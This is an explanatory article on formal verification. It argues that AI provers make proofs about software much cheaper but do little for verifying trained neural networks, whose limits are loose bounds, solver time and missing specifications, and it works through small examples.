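# Why cheaper proof writing does little for verifying neural networks themselves

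## What it means to prove a property of a program or a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The system may be a program, a chip, a communication protocol or a trained neural network. Testing runs the system on only a sample of those inputs, whereas a proof also covers the ones nobody thought to try. In 1949 Alan Turing proved in a short paper, *Checking a Large Routine*, that a small program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the style of today's program proofs back to that paper.

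Researchers now use the word "verification" for work on both programs and neural networks. AI systems have recently become able to write proofs about programs, which used to require rare specialists. How much this helps with networks depends on what a proof consists of in each case.

### A proof about a program

Take a program that computes the distance between two whole numbers. In Lean, a language in which people write both programs and proofs, it takes two lines:

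```
def gap (x y : Int) : Int :=
  if x - y < 0 then -(x - y) else x - y
```

Suppose the programmer wants to be sure that the answer is never negative. The specification, which is the formal statement of this property, is that gap(x, y) ≥ 0 for all integers x and y. Testing cannot prove this because there are infinitely many pairs. A proof needs two cases. If x − y is negative, the program returns −(x − y), which is positive. If x − y is not negative, the program returns x − y itself, which is zero or more. The proof is easy to find because the code already contains the argument. The programmer added the "if" to flip negative differences, and the proof uses the same reasoning.

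A specification covers only what it states. A program that returned 0 for every pair would also satisfy this one. To rule that program out, the specification needs a second clause requiring the result to equal x − y or y − x. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once machines write the proofs, the difficulty will move to knowing whether the property proved is the one people cared about.

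On paper, a reader has to trust the argument or redo it. A proof assistant takes over that work. It is a program, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write proofs as formal text and which checks them (in the words of Lean's own tutorial) "all the way down to basic axioms and rules". The proof about gap looks like this:

```
theorem gap_nonneg (x y : Int) : 0 ≤ gap x y := by
  unfold gap
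  split <;> omega
```

The first line is the specification. The next two lines contain commands called tactics. "unfold" replaces the name gap with its definition, "split" makes the two cases, and "omega" is a built-in procedure that finishes each case by integer arithmetic. Nobody has to trust these commands. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic must produce a complete proof in the core logic, and a minimal component called the kernel only checks such proofs. A bug in a tactic therefore cannot by itself get a false theorem past the kernel.

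In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who launched the Lean project in 2013, writes that a suitable kernel takes a few thousand lines of code. Because the kernel checks the proof, nobody has to trust the AI that proposed it. Kernels do have bugs, though. Lean's July 2026 release notes describe one, fixed in that release, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug.

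Checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one, because most of the choices at each step of the search lead nowhere. With ten plausible moves at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, but a checker only has to confirm the twenty steps of one. Turing and others also showed in the 1930s that no machine can do the whole search for every statement. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) presents the machine-checked proof as the remaining option, where a person or a machine constructs the proof and a small trusted program verifies each step.

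This is why an AI prover, meaning an AI system that writes proofs for a proof assistant to check, can still be useful if nine in ten of its attempts are wrong. The kernel rejects the wrong proofs and the AI tries again. Each step takes little computation to check, but the total grows with the number of steps. A proof that spells out $10^{20}$ steps takes about $10^{20}$ steps to check, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

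### A trained network as a fixed function

A neural network is also a program, though an odd one. It takes a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and usually applies a nonlinear step. The commonest such step in the networks that verifiers handle is the ReLU:

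$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

A ReLU is on and outputs z when z is positive, and is off and outputs 0 when z is negative. The first network in Albarghouthi's textbook has one input, x, and computes max(0, 2x + 1), so it outputs 7 at x = 3 and 0 at x = −2.

During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs fit the data. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is a fixed function from input numbers to output numbers. Large language models have billions of weights and use other operations besides the ReLU, but the calculation that turns a text into scores for the next word is still a fixed formula, though a very long one.

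The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 for all allowed inputs. Three points give the following values:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | y |
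|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three outputs lie below 2.5. That leaves infinitely many points in the square, and any one of them might break the property.

### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier is an automatic tool that takes a trained network and a specification and tries to prove or refute it. The specification has two parts, a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the question for a network f as

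$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

In the small example, P confines both inputs to [−1, 1] and Q is y ≤ 2.5. The verifier tries to find a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and violates Q, or to show that none exists. It returns proved, refuted or unknown, which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes as 1, −1 and 0. If Q were y ≤ 1.5, the first row of the table would be a counterexample.

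Anyone can confirm a refutation by running the network on the counterexample. The answer "proved" is harder to confirm, so some verifiers also produce a certificate, which is data that lets a separate checker confirm the result. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built a framework in which Lean does this checking for neural networks. They also warn that most verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round, so a theorem that holds for the formula can fail for the network as it runs.

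A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every question it accepts, given enough time. Soundness alone is not enough, since a tool that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. The rules of the field's annual competition treat a wrong answer as much worse than no answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring: a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Every question has a time limit, so even a complete tool can score zero on it.

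The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness: the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, with a given input $x_0$ and a distance ε,

$$\forall x:\; \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x_0))$$

where $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate. Albarghouthi's example is a photograph of a handwritten 7 with 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.1. The precondition then admits every image in which each pixel has moved by at most 0.1, and the network must read a 7 in all of them. Cordeiro and colleagues give a version for numerical outputs, in which the output may move by at most a small amount δ.

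Other properties come from the job the network does. One well-known benchmark is a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It scores each possible manoeuvre and recommends the one with the lowest score. Albarghouthi quotes one such property, that if the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500.

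The ReLU makes all of these questions hard because it is an "if", like the one in gap. Over the allowed inputs, the number z that enters a ReLU ranges over some interval. If the interval lies on one side of zero, the ReLU is always on or always off, and the verifier can replace it with plain arithmetic. If the interval contains both positive and negative numbers, the neuron is called unstable. In the small network, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

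A smaller input region usually leaves fewer cases to check. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives this as the reason local robustness is much easier to prove than robustness over a whole input domain. At the time, its verifier, Reluplex, could handle networks of several hundred neurons for local questions and only a few dozen for global ones.

An activation pattern specifies whether each ReLU is on or off. The first three rows of the table have the patterns on–on, on–off and off–off, in that order. Within one pattern the network is linear. With both ReLUs on, for instance, $y = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$. The survey *SoK* (2020) reports that verifiers that split a problem into cases depend on this linearity.

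In theory, neural networks are easier to verify than ordinary software. A finite ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, so a verifier can in principle check them all, which makes complete verification possible. Ordinary software has no such guarantee, because its loops may run for an unpredictable number of iterations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

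### Reasons in programs, numbers in networks

In practice, a person or AI system proving something about a program usually starts from the designer's reasons for expecting it to work and turns them into steps that a kernel accepts. Turing's proof already had this form. Wiedijk, in *A large routine*, points to its invariants, statements that remain true each time the program goes round a loop. When an AI agent recently rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, it proved what the library was designed to ensure, that decompressing compressed data returns the original (for inputs under a gigabyte). A trained network offers no such starting point. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common view of networks as programs that emerge from data "without direct human guidance on how to perform the computation". No code comment or designer can explain why a particular weight is 0.0317. So the user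 gives the network and the specification to a solver, which builds the proof, if it finds one, from case splits and numerical bounds.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since automatic solvers also exist for ordinary C programs and some networks do have reasons behind their weights. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language descriptions, without data or training. The paper proved 12 of 15 such networks exact on every input of a stated domain, one of them after correcting a single constant, each in about a minute of computing time or less. One of these networks tests card numbers against the standard checksum. It has 31,298 weights and $10^{16}$ possible inputs, but the proof took a tenth of a second because it only had to follow 145 intermediate states.

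So neural networks are not inherently hard to verify. These weights were small whole numbers or short binary fractions, each placed for a purpose, and the proofs could use that structure. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also say that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule of this kind. People mostly train networks for tasks where nobody can write the rule down, such as recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi.

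## The labour cost of software proofs and how AI has cut it

Before AI systems could write proofs, very few programs had proofs of correctness, because the work took specialists years. The best-known of these is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that manages memory and lets programs communicate. Its proof shows that the C code behaves exactly as specified for every input. According to Kleppmann, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and proving it correct took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C.

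CompCert is a C compiler, a program that translates C into machine code. A compiler bug can turn a correct program into a faulty one, so CompCert's developers proved in Rocq that its translation preserves the program's meaning. As Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec*, the method is to show that each construct of the language translates correctly, then extend this to whole programs by induction on their structure. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* dates the compiler to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

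The developers of both systems wrote the code with its proof in mind. Existing code was harder to verify because somebody first had to work out what it was meant to do.

Kleppmann argues that such projects are rare because they are expensive. If a proof would cost $2 million and the bugs it would remove would cost the developer $300,000, the developer will live with the bugs, especially since users bear much of the damage. Expertise was also a constraint. Kleppmann's self-described "wild guess" is that a few hundred people in the world knew how to write proofs like seL4's.

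### What proof engineers spent their time on

Proof engineering is the work of writing and maintaining machine-checked proofs about software. The two-line program gap needed little of it, because its proof had only two cases. A loop needs more, since nobody knows in advance how many times it will run. This program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
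```

The specification is that for every whole number n ≥ 0, the final value of s is n(n + 1)/2. To prove it, the engineer has to find an invariant that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here it is

$$s = \frac{i(i+1)}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad i \le n$$

The proof has three steps. At the start both s and i are 0, so the invariant holds. A pass through the loop raises i by one and adds the new i to s, which gives

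$$\frac{i(i+1)}{2} + (i+1) = \frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2}$$

and this is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. The loop only makes the pass when i < n, so i ≤ n still holds afterwards. Finally, the loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Together with i ≤ n, this means that i = n, and the formula becomes the one in the specification.

The clause i ≤ n is easy to forget, and the last step fails without it. An engineer usually discovers a missing clause when the proof gets stuck, adds it, and then has to show that every pass through the loop preserves it too. In an operating system, the invariants describe whole data structures. An invariant might be that no two programs own the same piece of memory, and every operation that touches memory then needs its own proof that it preserves that invariant.

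Long proofs also need lemmas, which are intermediate statements that an engineer proves once and uses many times. Choosing them takes judgement, because a lemma must be strong enough to help but not so strong that it is false. Each lemma needs a proof script, the list of tactics that the proof assistant runs to construct the proof.

The work does not end when the proof is complete. Suppose a colleague rewrites the loop to count down:

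```
s = 0
i = n
while i > 0:
    s = s + i
    i = i - 1
```

The answer is the same and so is the specification, but the old invariant is now false before the loop even starts (unless n is 0). The new proof needs a different one:

$$s = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} - \frac{i(i+1)}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad i \ge 0$$

In a large system, one change to a shared data structure can break hundreds of scripts this way, and somebody has to repair them all.

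Automatic tools took over some of this work long before language models did. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier sends many proof steps to SMT solvers, programs that decide logical formulas involving arithmetic and similar theories. Users often still have to write the loop invariants and other annotations themselves. One kind of annotation names a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and cannot fall forever, which proves that the loop ends. For the first version of the program above, that quantity is n − i. Most software developers have never learned to write these annotations, so Dafny's creators proposed having a language model suggest them.

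### AI provers in 2026

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. A specialist still had to guide the AI, but Kleppmann expected full automation within a few years. Kleppmann also thought the culture of software development might soon hold verification back more than the technology did.

A project from the first half of 2026 is an example of the guided stage. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Lean to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the result came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. AI therefore made the project roughly four times as fast. Anthropic's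 Claude models repaired broken proofs, copied patterns from one case to another and handled routine cases. Sergey remained in charge throughout and had to supply the new proof strategies, and the reasoning about calls between functions alone took two days.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to some part of the library. The team turned the expected outcome of 239 such tests into a formal property: for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion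 or a memory-safety error (such as reading memory that does not belong to it). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), which also lists the conditions. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and assume a fixed memory budget and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system's behaviour. They do not cover the parts of a library that the chosen entry points never reach. The property also does not require the library to produce correct output, so a decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would pass if it never crashed. Claude also patched bugs during the work, so some of the proofs apply to repaired code, and some targets remained unproved.

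Without AI, experts would have needed about 2,000 person-years to write the 180 million lines, at the rate of roughly 80,000 to 90,000 lines a year implied by the estimate for Move. seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year would give 18,000 person-years, but that rate is a poor guide. Human engineers would probably also have found shorter proofs, which would have reduced the labour further. Even 2,000 person-years is far more work than anyone would have paid for to show that some free libraries do not crash.

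Google DeepMind followed in November with a harder property, using its system AlphaProof Code on libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messenger Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes three components. An AI agent writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance. A formal model defines what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors. Other agents then search for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification.

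The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as over three million.) The proofs cover the handshake in which two users agree on their first secret key, and the procedure that keeps replacing keys as they exchange messages. The properties proved include forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys cannot use them to read older messages, and post-compromise security, which means that the conversation can become private again after such a theft. Cryptographers had long proved properties like these about protocols on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that theirs are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

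Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), drawing on DeepMind's account, reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. The team also tested whether the system would notice real flaws by putting two old bugs, which Signal's developers had already fixed, back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Two bugs are a small sample, but the test shows that the specifications were not so weak that any code would satisfy them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover only a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, and leave out the rest of libsignal.

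Both projects proved things about compiled machine code, whereas human teams had usually worked with source code, which is easier to read. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a proof about the compiled program holds even if the compiler has bugs, and that the same method works for code from many languages. Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, combined AI models with expert guidance to prove how a complete Linux program behaves on x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers. Proofs about machine code are longer and more tedious to write, but the tedium matters much less when an AI writes them.

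### Why the method works on software

The kernel catches an AI prover's mistakes and also makes it possible to divide the work. Once the kernel has accepted a lemma, other agents can use it without checking its proof themselves, so hundreds of agents can work on one program. Human teams benefit too, but a company can add agents much faster than it can train proof engineers.

Reducing the labour of writing proofs would help little if the proofs had to be astronomically long. No proof could go through every possible input one by one, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Proofs are short enough to write because programmers had reasons for writing the code as they did.

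Suppose a program reads a file whose first byte gives a length n, then copies n bytes into a space that holds 100. A byte can be as large as 255, so a careful programmer has the program reject the file if n > 100. The proof that the copy fits has two cases. If n > 100, the program copies nothing, and if n ≤ 100, the bytes fit. The proof doesn't depend on what the bytes are, so the same few lines cover every possible file.

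Suppose the programmer forgot the check. The prover has to show that n ≤ 100 but can establish only that n ≤ 255, so it gets stuck where the bug is. An attempted proof can therefore reveal errors that testing has missed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude found bugs in the libraries that had gone undetected for years.

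### The work that remains for people

A kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it cannot check whether the definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem is the one people wanted. The Signal proofs rest on 26,000 lines of such definitions, consisting of specifications and a processor model. These lines are only 0.4% of the size of the proofs, but they are three times as long as all of seL4's C code, and an error in them could make a theorem worthless.

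Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, argue that cheap proofs have moved the bottleneck to deciding what a program should do. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations can be interrupted halfway. A prover cannot settle these questions, because they depend on what the program is for.

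AI systems can also draft specifications, but so far less reliably than they write proofs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark for tools that translate mathematics into Lean. One tool was given a deliberately false step, "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$". (The right answer is 45, since $3^{x+2} = 9 \times 3^x$.) The tool's translation made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became a provable theorem whose proof the kernel would correctly accept.

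The same thing can happen with software. When one research team asked for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but barely reflected Etcd's actual code. Such formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning.

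Kleppmann is less worried about this because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He thinks a world in which specifications are the hard part is still a better one. That seems right for software, and the October project shows one way to reduce the work of writing specifications. The team could reuse one kind of specification 239 times because "the program does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every library.

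### Why the saving does little for neural networks

None of this labour-saving carries over automatically to a trained network. The argument has four premises:

1. AI provers cut the labour of writing proofs.
2. Neural network verifiers already run with almost no proof writing by people.
3. What limits these verifiers is loose bounds, solver time and missing specifications.
4. Cheaper proof text removes none of these limits.

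If all four are true, cheaper proof writing does little for verifying networks themselves.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, even though the largest results come from companies that sell the AI models involved. A proof checker's kernel gives the same result no matter who runs it. DeepMind has published its Lean development and Anthropic is releasing some of its proofs, so outsiders can check them.

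The second premise holds because nobody has to suggest an invariant or write a lemma once the verifier has the network and the specification. People do write proofs about verifiers, for instance to show that a checker for their certificates is sound, and an AI prover can help a good deal with that. But people write such a proof once for a given tool, and it does not make the tool any faster on the next network.

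The third premise involves three limits. Fast methods often give bounds too loose to settle whether a property holds. With exact methods, the number of cases to check can double with every unstable neuron. Finally, nobody has formally defined what it means for a chatbot to be harmless.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. Reducing the labour of writing a proof does not necessarily make the proof shorter. If a proof has to cover a billion cases, a solver can already write them all out without human help, and the obstacle is the number of cases. An AI could reduce that obstacle by finding a proof with a thousand cases or a better algorithm for solvers, but this would take a mathematical discovery about networks as well as the ability to write proofs with less labour.

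A simple sum shows how much depends on where the money goes. Let the total cost of verifying something be

$$C = S + L + K$$

where S is the cost of the specification, L is the cost of writing proofs (whether it goes on salaries or on AI fees) and K is the cost of the computation that solvers and checkers need. Suppose that L makes up a share p of the total, and that AI makes proof writing k times cheaper. The share of the original cost that remains is

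$$(1 - p) + \frac{p}{k}$$

The following shares are illustrative and do not come from measurements. They assume a hundredfold cut, so k = 100:

| | Specification and computation | Proof writing before | Proof writing after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software project | 10% | 90% | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| Neural network | 95% | 5% | 0.05% | 95.05% |

The software project now costs about a ninth of what it did. The network project costs almost the same as before, and even free proofs would cut its original cost by only 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take.

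The software row also fits what Tolmach and Klaus observe. After the cut, specification and computation make up 10 of the remaining 10.9 points, or 92% of the total, although neither has grown.

For large networks, the table if anything overstates the benefit of cheaper proof writing, because it assumes that someone could pay the full cost and get an answer. If a solver would need longer than anyone can wait, no budget can cover K, and reducing L does not bring the answer closer. The same is true of S if nobody knows how to write the specification.

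## Why fast bounds on a network's output are too loose

The small network with two ReLUs still has no proof that y ≤ 2.5. Fast verifiers try to prove this without checking every activation pattern. They compute a number that y can never exceed and compare it with 2.5. If the number is 2.5 or less, the property holds. If it is larger, the verifier returns "unknown", because y may never reach that number.

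A fast bound comes from a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot. The verifier remains sound because any bound that holds for the relaxation also holds for the network. But the relaxation allows so much extra behavior that the bound is too loose.

### Three upper bounds for one small network

The network again, with both inputs between −1 and 1:

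$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The true maximum of y is 2. Depending on the activation pattern, y equals 0, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ or $2x_1$, and none of these exceeds 2 on the square.

Interval arithmetic, the crudest method, keeps only the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ range from −2 to 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each range from 0 to 2, and the method gives the bound y ≤ 4. But y cannot reach 4, because both ReLUs would have to output 2 at once, and $h_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$ while $h_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$.

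The triangle relaxation is more careful. Over the range from −2 to 2, the graph of a ReLU lies inside the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The three sides of the triangle give three linear constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding up the last one for both neurons gives

$$y \le \left(\frac{z_1}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

This improves on 4 because $x_2$ cancels out, but 3 is still more than 2.5. At (1, 0), for example, each ReLU outputs 1, but its triangle allows up to 1.5.

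A constraint on both neurons together does better:

$$h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 1$$

The inequality holds in all four patterns. If both ReLUs are off, the left side is 0, and $x_1 + 1$ is at least 0. If only $h_1$ is on, the left side is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at most $x_1 + 1$ because $x_2 \le 1$. The case with only $h_2$ on is the same with the sign of $x_2$ reversed. If both are on, the left side is $2x_1$, which is at most $x_1 + 1$ because $x_1 \le 1$. So $y \le x_1 + 1 \le 2$, which proves the property, and 2 is also the exact maximum of $y$.

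The triangle is the tightest description of a single ReLU that linear constraints on h and z alone can give. The triangle bound fails because it treats the neurons one at a time and ignores the link between them. Both take the same two inputs, and a change in $x_2$ moves one up exactly as far as it moves the other down.

For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the triangle is

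$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}$$

The gap between the top side and the true ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals $-ul/(u - l)$, or 1 in the small network. The gap shrinks to zero at both ends of the range, so a wide range does not always mean a large error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares a neuron with range −2 to 18 and another with range −4 to 4. The gap is 1 for the wide neuron at z = 8 and 2 for the narrow neuron at z = 0.

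### Carrying linear bounds back through the layers

Real networks have many layers, and interval bounds get looser as layers are added, even without ReLUs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, and the next computes $a + b$ and $a - b$. Since $a + b$ is just $2x_1$, it lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of $a$ and $b$, which are −2 to 2 each, so it returns −4 to 4. Each such pair of layers doubles the interval's width relative to the true range, so after ten pairs the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

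A method from 2018 called CROWN avoids this by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. It starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a straight line. For an upper bound on the output, a ReLU with a positive weight gets a line above it, and one with a negative weight gets a line below it.
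3. Substitute the formula for each z in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left.

The result is a linear formula, $y \le a \cdot x + b$, that holds for every allowed input. If each input can move by at most ε from a centre $x_0$, the largest value of that formula is

$$a \cdot x_0 + b + \varepsilon \|a\|_1$$

where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For the small network, the formula is $x_1 + 2$, the centre is (0, 0) and ε = 1, which gives 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 as before.

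The line above a ReLU is the top side of its triangle. For the line below there is a choice, because h ≥ αz holds for every α between 0 and 1. The choice matters. Suppose the output were $h_1 - h_2$ instead. The upper bound would then be

$$\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 - \alpha(x_1 - x_2)$$

With α = 1, its largest value on the square is 3, and with α = 0 it is 2, the true maximum. An improved version, α-CROWN, searches for the best α for every neuron. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this search adds no looseness when the ReLUs' inputs really can take every combination of values in their ranges. The bounds are loose only because the method assumes this even when it is false.

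CROWN takes little compute. It needs the range of every ReLU before it can draw the lines, and it gets each range by running the same backward procedure from that neuron. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*). But the calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well, and Chiu and colleagues report that methods of this kind scale to networks with millions of neurons.

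A verifier could instead give all the triangle constraints to a linear programming solver, which finds the exact maximum they allow. The resulting bound is never looser than CROWN's, but it takes much longer to compute. Li and colleagues point out that such solvers usually run on ordinary processors and cannot keep up with a graphics processor bounding thousands of subproblems in parallel.

### Why the error builds up

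The range of each ReLU depends on the bounds for the layers before it, so loose early bounds make later ones looser. Suppose the small network's output feeds into one more neuron, ReLU(y − 2.2). Since y never exceeds 2, this neuron is always off and a verifier could delete it. But a verifier that has only established y ≤ 3 must allow the neuron an input as high as 0.8. It then has to treat the neuron as unstable and draw a triangle for it, which allows outputs up to 0.8 when the real output is always 0. If the next layer multiplies that output by a weight of 10, the error can reach 8.

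*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) warns that the error of neuron-by-neuron bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers. As a result, according to the survey *SoK*, verifiers based on linear relaxations could not certify any useful robustness in networks of more than about ten layers. That judgement is several years old and concerns networks without special training.

The size of the input region matters too, for two reasons. A larger region turns more neurons unstable, and it makes the triangle of each unstable neuron bigger. The small network shows both:

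| Allowed $x_1$ | Allowed $x_2$ | True maximum of y | Triangle bound | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the smallest region both ReLUs are always on, so the bound is exact. In the middle one the bound is slightly loose but still good enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. Exact verifiers therefore split a hard problem into smaller cases and bound each one, which leaves them with many cases to check.

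### The convex relaxation barrier

In the late 2010s researchers published a series of fast verifiers, each with somewhat better lines or a better way of combining them. Salman and colleagues showed that the verifiers based on linear constraints for one neuron at a time all belonged to a single family, and that none could give tighter bounds than the exact solution of the triangle constraints. To measure this limit, they computed the exact solution, which is impractical for ordinary use. For every neuron in a network, a solver found the tightest range that the triangles of the earlier layers allowed, and those ranges were used to draw the triangles for the next layer. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

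The following results are for a network that classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The network counts as failing on an image if it misclassifies the image or any altered version within distance ε of it.

| Training | ε | Shown to fail | Not certified by the best triangle bound | Not certified by a fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
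| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.4% | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% | 61.6% | 71.3% |

The years of computing moved the fast bound only modestly towards the true answer. Some of the remaining gap could have been real failures that the search for counterexamples had missed. An exact solver, given an hour for each problem, ruled this out for much of the gap. For the network trained on attacked images, it proved that at most 34.4% of images can fail. So at least 27% of the images were safe, but no verifier in the family could have proved them safe.

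Salman and colleagues also measured the gap as a distance. For ten digit images, they compared the largest ε that each method could certify with the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded. For networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest successful attack ε was 1.5 to 5 times the largest certified ε. On small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large.

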